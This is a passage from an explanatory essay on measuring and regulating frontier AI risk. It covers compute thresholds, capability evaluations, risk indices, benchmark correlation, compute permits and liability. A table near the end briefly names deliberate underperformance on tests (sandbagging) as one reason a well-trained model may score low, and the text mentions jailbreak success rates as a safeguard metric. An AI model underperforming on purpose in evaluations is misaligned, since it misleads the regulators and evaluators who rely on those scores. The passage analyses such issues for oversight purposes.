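Separate indicators could therefore support most of what AI regulators now do, but not a tax or a market. Some financial incentives don't need a common unit either. *AI Cap-and-Trade* mentions a deposit that a developer would pay and get back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set period. The regulator would have to set the size of the deposit and define a safety problem, but would not have to decide how many FLOP equal one break-in.

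### Using indicators in sequence

Koessler and colleagues would use compute as a first filter and capability thresholds to decide when a developer has to add safeguards. They would use risk estimates to help set those thresholds.

For example, a regulator might decide that AI must not add more than a few percentage points to the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of damage. Risk modellers would then estimate how good at hacking an AI system would have to be to exceed that limit, and evaluators would test for that level of skill. American nuclear regulators already use risk limits indirectly like this, to decide which safety measures are adequate. Koessler and colleagues think an explicit limit makes it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting more risk. They also worry that such a limit would encourage companies to produce low risk estimates, so they want the estimates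 to inform capability thresholds without dictating them.

The sequence needs no exchange rate, because each figure has a threshold on its own scale. Its weakness is that a model has to be caught at every stage. If the compute filter picks up 90% of dangerous models, and evaluations recognise 80% of the ones they cover, the two together find

0.9 × 0.8 = 72%

If either indicator could trigger safeguards on its own, and the two failed independently, together they would find 98% (1 − 0.1 × 0.2). But that would require evaluating every model, which the filter is supposed to avoid.

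A cheaper remedy is to let other evidence bring in a model that the filter has missed. The EU's AI Act does this. When the Commission considers whether a model below 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, it has to take account of seven criteria in the Act's Annex XIII:

1. the number of parameters
2. the quality or size of the training data
3. training compute
4. the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
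5. benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
6. its reach in the EU market
7. the number of registered end-users

Annex XIII does not weight its criteria. Its only firm number concerns reach, which the Commission presumes to be high once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission can therefore act on a small but dangerous model that any formula would have missed, but a company cannot calculate beforehand whether the Commission will designate its model. The list does not include incidents, although they are the only direct evidence of harm.

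### Pairing risks with controls

The paired indicators that Campos and colleagues recommend also avoid a common currency. Each pair covers one kind of harm, so nobody has to compare a cyberattack with an epidemic. Within a pair, any two of these determine the third: the level of risk that society will accept, the capability threshold, and how well the safeguards must work once a model crosses that threshold.

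One of their examples of an acceptable level is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. Imagine that 50 groups a year would attempt this, and that a model at the capability threshold would give each of them a 2% chance of success if it had no safeguards. On average, one attack a year would succeed. For the yearly chance of any success to stay below 10%, the average has to fall to about 0.105, since

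1 − e^(−0.105) ≈ 10%

The safeguards therefore have to stop nearly 90% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. If the next model doubles each group's chance to 4%, the safeguards have to stop about 95%.

The calculation depends on an estimate of the number of groups. If there were 200 instead of 50, the safeguards on the first model would have to stop about 97%. A pair of thresholds is only as good as the risk model that connects them, although a developer can compensate for some of the uncertainty by setting a stricter requirement.

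Companies have set few numerical thresholds for either risk indicators or safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds for risk indicators, and none scored above 10% on numerical thresholds for the safeguards that prevent misuse. For instance, no company had promised to keep the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) below 1%. Many policies used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without quantifying them. One exception was OpenAI, which set its threshold for AI self-improvement at progress equal to a generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

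These scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more or less than its policy promises. SaferAI produced both the framework and the assessment based on it, and a developer with a different but sensible approach could score badly. But readers can easily check the documents to confirm that the numbers are missing. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on monitoring dangers outside the company, such as the skill of attackers. Without such monitoring, a company would not notice if the 50 groups in the example became 200.

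Some policies also made safeguards depend on what competitors did. Anthropic's allowed it to lower its requirements if another developer had already released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If every company reasoned this way, each could follow its policy while the total risk rose. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" problem.

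### Merging benchmarks into an index

The Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard, combines its indicators into a single score, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) built it from 19 benchmarks and used it to rate 18 models in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. The benchmarks cover risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The index counts only a model's answers to altered versions of the published questions, some set in simulated workplaces, because the model may have been trained on the originals.

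Users of the dashboard can choose between an average and a worst case, which takes a model's lowest score on each question across all the versions. Switching to the worst case lowers the models' scores by 14 to 37 points. Part of the fall is automatic, since the lowest of several scores cannot be higher than their average, but its size varies enough between models to change the ranking. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 4 31B both average about 72, less than a tenth of a point apart, but in the worst case Gemma scores 50 and Llama 36. The worst case is more relevant to misuse, because a criminal can reword a request until one version works. The average is more relevant to people who ask once and take the answer they get.

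Users also have to decide how much a model's capability should count against it. The index combines the safety score s with a capability score c:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

The weight w ranges from 0, where only behaviour counts, to 1, where only capability counts. For example, a capable, well-behaved model might have s = 88 and c = 55, and a weaker, worse-behaved one might have s = 60 and c = 15.

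| Weight on capability | Capable, well-behaved model | Weaker, worse-behaved model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 74 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 71 |

The order reverses at a weight of about 0.38. The benchmarks cannot show whether the right weight is above or below that, because the weight is an exchange rate between behaviour and capability, and finding it requires knowing how much harm each leads to.

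The overall score contains another, less obvious exchange rate. It matches the plain average of the scores for the four kinds of risk, so a point on manipulation counts as much as a point on weapons. In the comparison of companies, xAI (59.6) and the Chinese developer Z.ai (59.3) have nearly equal overall scores, although xAI is ten points ahead on cyberattacks and behind on both manipulation and loss of control.

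Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and fill in a questionnaire. Twenty felt they understood which direction of the scale was safer, but only ten felt they understood what the score does not represent. The sample was small and the answers were self-reported. Even so, the participants were using a dashboard designed to show its assumptions, and a newspaper that prints the overall grade would leave most of those assumptions out.

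### How much do 19 benchmarks tell us?

Nineteen benchmarks sound like a lot of evidence, but if they share the same errors, they may provide little more than one. Statisticians can express this as an effective number of tests. Suppose each of n tests has an error of the same typical size, and the errors of any two tests have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is then

variance of one test's error × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

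With independent errors, it would be the variance of one test's error divided by n. The correlated tests are therefore worth as much as this number of independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 19 tests and an illustrative correlation of 0.8:

19 ÷ (1 + 18 × 0.8) = 19 ÷ 15.4 ≈ 1.2

Adding more tests of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number of tests cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. With a correlation of 0.2, the same 19 tests would count as about four.

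Scores on capability benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so the subject of a test makes little difference to how it ranks models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports preliminary results in which all 28 pairs among eight benchmarks were positively correlated. This agreement lets Epoch AI combine many benchmarks into a single scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

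Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* adds that some of these correlations are inflated. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, so two benchmarks that cover a long period will agree even if they would rank this year's models differently. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one large component accounted for much of the variation in scores. A second, borderline component seemed to separate models good at agent tasks from those good at vision and perhaps mathematics.

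The formula concerns errors, but Epoch AI measured scores, so 0.73 can't be put straight into it. Two accurate thermometers in the same room agree almost perfectly because they respond to the same temperature. Likewise, benchmarks may agree because they all measure general capability well. But a regulator worried about biological weapons wants to know how well a model can help with such a weapon. The gap between that ability and general capability is then an error that all the benchmarks share, and adding more of them does not reduce it.

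Safety benchmarks can have the same problem. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues found the one dimension on which models differed most across a set of capability benchmarks, scored each model on it, and calculated how closely safety scores correlated with these capability scores. Many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. On such a benchmark, a developer could report progress on safety just by making its model more capable.

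More recent work complicates this result. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Accuracy on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model, so readers may unknowingly be looking at a reasoning score. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a median correlation of only 0.22 between safety benchmarks for AI agents and did not conclude that they measured one underlying quality.

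Weak correlations between the tests could mean that they measure separate parts of safety, in which case it helps to have all of them and an average will hide the differences. They could also mean that the tests mostly measure noise and format. Desai and colleagues found that some benchmarks agreed more with others of the same format than with others on the same subject. Finding out which explanation applies requires reading the test questions.

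### Sources that fail for different reasons

A second source of evidence is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the first. Say an evaluation misses one dangerous model in five. If a second check also misses one in five, for unrelated reasons, both will miss

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

If the second check is a similar evaluation, and its failures have a correlation of 0.8 with those of the first, both will miss

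0.04 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 17%

The unrelated check reduces the missed cases from 20% to 4%, while the similar one barely reduces them at all.

Compute, evaluations and incident counts have mostly different weaknesses. A compute total is misleading when a developer uses distillation, an evaluation is misleading when the tester allows too little time, and an incident count is misleading when victims don't report what happened. But if one company reports its own compute, runs its own evaluations and keeps its own incident log, one dishonest manager can distort all three. Cloud bills, an outside evaluator's results and victims' reports would make a much stronger combination because different parties hold the records.

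Independent sources will sometimes disagree, and the disagreement can itself be informative.

| Readings | Possible explanations | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Low compute, high capability | Distillation, better methods or undeclared training | Cloud records and the source of the training data |
| High compute, low capability | A weak test, deliberate underperformance or a failed training run | The test logs, then a repeat with a larger budget |
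| High capability, few incidents | Good safeguards, restricted access or unreported harm | The safeguards, and reports from victims |
| Low capability, many incidents | Heavy use, or a danger the tests leave out | Incidents per use, and the details of each case |

Averaging the indicators would hide any disagreement between them. A model with an alarming evaluation score and a reassuring incident record would be rated moderately risky, and that rating might be wrong regardless of which indicator was accurate.

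For a decision about safeguards, a high reading should usually count for more than a low one, because distillation, small test budgets and unreported incidents all lower the figures. The simplest rule is to act when any indicator crosses its threshold, but this increases false alarms. If three independent indicators each flag 10% of harmless models, together they flag 27% (1 − 0.9^3). That may be acceptable if an alarm leads to another test, but much less so if it blocks a release.

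### Can permits put a price on risk?

Christoph's compute permits are the best attempt so far at a single unit, because they adjust compute for risk. A regulator would decide which training runs were high-stakes and cap the total compute available for them. Each developer would need permits for its run, and independent evaluations would set a multiplier:

permits needed = training compute × risk multiplier

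Developers with stronger safeguards would get a lower multiplier, so safety work would save them money. Developers could trade permits. Random audits and rising penalties would discourage cheating.

Two training runs each use 10^26 FLOP. Run A has a multiplier of 0.5 and needs 5 × 10^25 permits. Run B has a multiplier of 2 and needs 2 × 10^26, four times as many. If B's developer cancels the run and sells the permits, developers with the same multiplier as A can use them for 4 × 10^26 FLOP of training. Whether this exchange is safe depends on how dangerous each run really is.

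| True danger of a FLOP in B, compared with A | Risk from the new runs, compared with the cancelled one |
|---|---|
| The same | 4 times as high |
| 4 times as high | The same |
| 16 times as high | A quarter |

The number of permits in use is the same in every row, but the cap keeps risk steady only if B's compute is four times as dangerous. To set the multipliers correctly, the regulator would have to know how much harm to expect from each run. If it knew that, it could cap expected harm instead of compute. SaferAI's risk models are still too rough for either purpose.

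Timing is also a problem. A developer needs its permits before training, but evaluators cannot test a model until it exists. The regulator could use a provisional multiplier, based on the company's previous model, and correct it later, but by then the developer would have used the compute and any dangerous model would already exist.

Christoph replies that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all". He points out that the EU's carbon market began with too many permits and a collapse in prices, yet emissions covered by the scheme have since fallen by about 47%. But officials could correct the EU's mistake by tightening the cap, because a tonne of CO2 still did the same damage. A tighter cap would not correct wrong multipliers, which are a fault in the unit itself. It would make permits more expensive and give developers a stronger reason to move towards whatever the multipliers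 underrated.

That movement could cancel out the benefit. Suppose permits lead developers to give up 20 units of training, but they replace half of it with methods that escape the scheme and carry twice the risk per unit:

change in risk = −20 + (10 × 2) = 0

Imperfect pricing would help if developers substituted less or chose safer substitutes, but it would do harm if they substituted more. Christoph's claim is therefore a prediction about how developers would respond, and nobody has yet tried such a scheme.

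His other comparison, with banks, is closer. Bank regulators require capital in proportion to a bank's assets, weighted by estimated risk. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the rules gave top-rated mortgage securities low weights, and banks bought large amounts of securities that later lost much of their value. Regulators kept the risk weights afterwards and added a leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total exposure and ignores the weights. The leverage ratio is also imperfect, but it fails for different reasons.

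*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) draws on the same banking rules to define a unit called Effective Compute-at-Risk, which multiplies a model's training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for autonomy and one for reach. Including reach is an improvement on plain compute because the figure changes when a company connects its model to more systems. But an autonomy score of 1 means the most autonomous system seen so far. If a new system were twice as autonomous, an older model's score could drop from 1 to 0.5, halving its measured risk without making it any safer. The paper describes this adjustment to the frontier as an advantage, and it may be one for ranking models in a given year. But a fixed cap needs a unit that means the same thing from one year to the next, so Effective Compute-at-Risk is unsuitable for setting one.

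Permits might still be worth having for other reasons, such as raising money for audits or slowing the growth of the largest training runs. A multiplier also gives a developer a reason to keep improving its safeguards beyond the minimum, which a threshold does not. Regulators who don't use pricing can still require evaluations and safeguards, without knowing any exchange rate. Christoph presents permits as one layer among several, alongside evaluations and incident reports.

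### Expected damage in money

Money is a more natural unit than compute because it can measure the harm itself. Losses from fraud and ransomware are already measured in dollars. Campos and colleagues would prefer society to state the risk it accepts as a limited chance of a given amount of economic damage per year.

Deaths, injuries and violations of people's rights need a conversion, and companies' own policies show how far apart the conversions can be. Stelling and colleagues quote a threshold from xAI of more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. Treating the two as equal implies

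$1 billion ÷ 100 = $10 million per death

OpenAI's policy treats a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. This implies roughly $100 million per victim, ten times the other company's figure, even though OpenAI counts injuries as well as deaths. Neither company was trying to put a price on life, and OpenAI's figures are deliberately loose. But anyone adding up harms across companies would have to choose a rate, which no measurement of AI could determine.

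Calculating expected damage also requires a probability, and neither company gives one. Probability estimates are least reliable for rare catastrophes, where regulators most want to know the total expected damage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that cost-benefit analysis works poorly under deep uncertainty and for harms that nobody can quantify.

Liability law avoids some of these difficulties because it applies after the harm has happened. A court can base damages for a cyberattack on what the victim lost, rather than on a forecast from a benchmark. The prospect of paying damages gives developers a financial reason to be careful, provided that victims can prove who was responsible and the company can pay. A company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would probably go bankrupt before paying it all, so the threat of liability is weakest for the largest disasters.

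### Discretion and hidden trade-offs

Critics of a portfolio can fairly object that it leaves too much room for choice. A company with 19 test results can publicise the best one and explain away the worst. If each test had a 10% chance of flattering a model by luck, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one flattering result would be

1 − 0.9^19 ≈ 86%

Regulators can also cite whichever indicator supports what they already wanted to do. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' policies used wording such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and often left it unclear who had the final say. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has broken such a promise.

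Combining the indicators into a single number does not remove this freedom, because its designers have to make the same choices when they set the weights. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that a numerical score can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, especially when people use it to compare different kinds of risk. The paper lists economic damage, physical harm, the erosion of trust and violations of rights as risks that may be impossible to put on one scale. It also leaves open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

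Averaging safety scores lets good results on some risks offset a bad result on another, often without anyone noticing. Suppose a model scores 95 out of 100 for safety on three kinds of risk and 15 on biological weapons. Its average is 75, the same as that of a model that scores 75 on all four, but few people would consider the two equally safe to release. A portfolio of indicators can prevent this by including a minimum for each risk. For catastrophic risks, this seems clearly better than an average. For lesser harms, some offsetting may be reasonable, because a strict minimum on every test could block a useful model over a minor fault.

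The objection about discretion is the easier of the two to meet. A regulator can publish the indicators, thresholds and consequences before any results arrive, and require companies to disclose every result. Some judgment will remain, but rules can limit it. Koessler and colleagues report that in Britain's nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those two levels, operators have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which is a matter of judgment. AI regulators could do the same with capability scores by requiring safeguards above an upper threshold, asking for nothing more below a lower one, and making developers justify their decisions in between.
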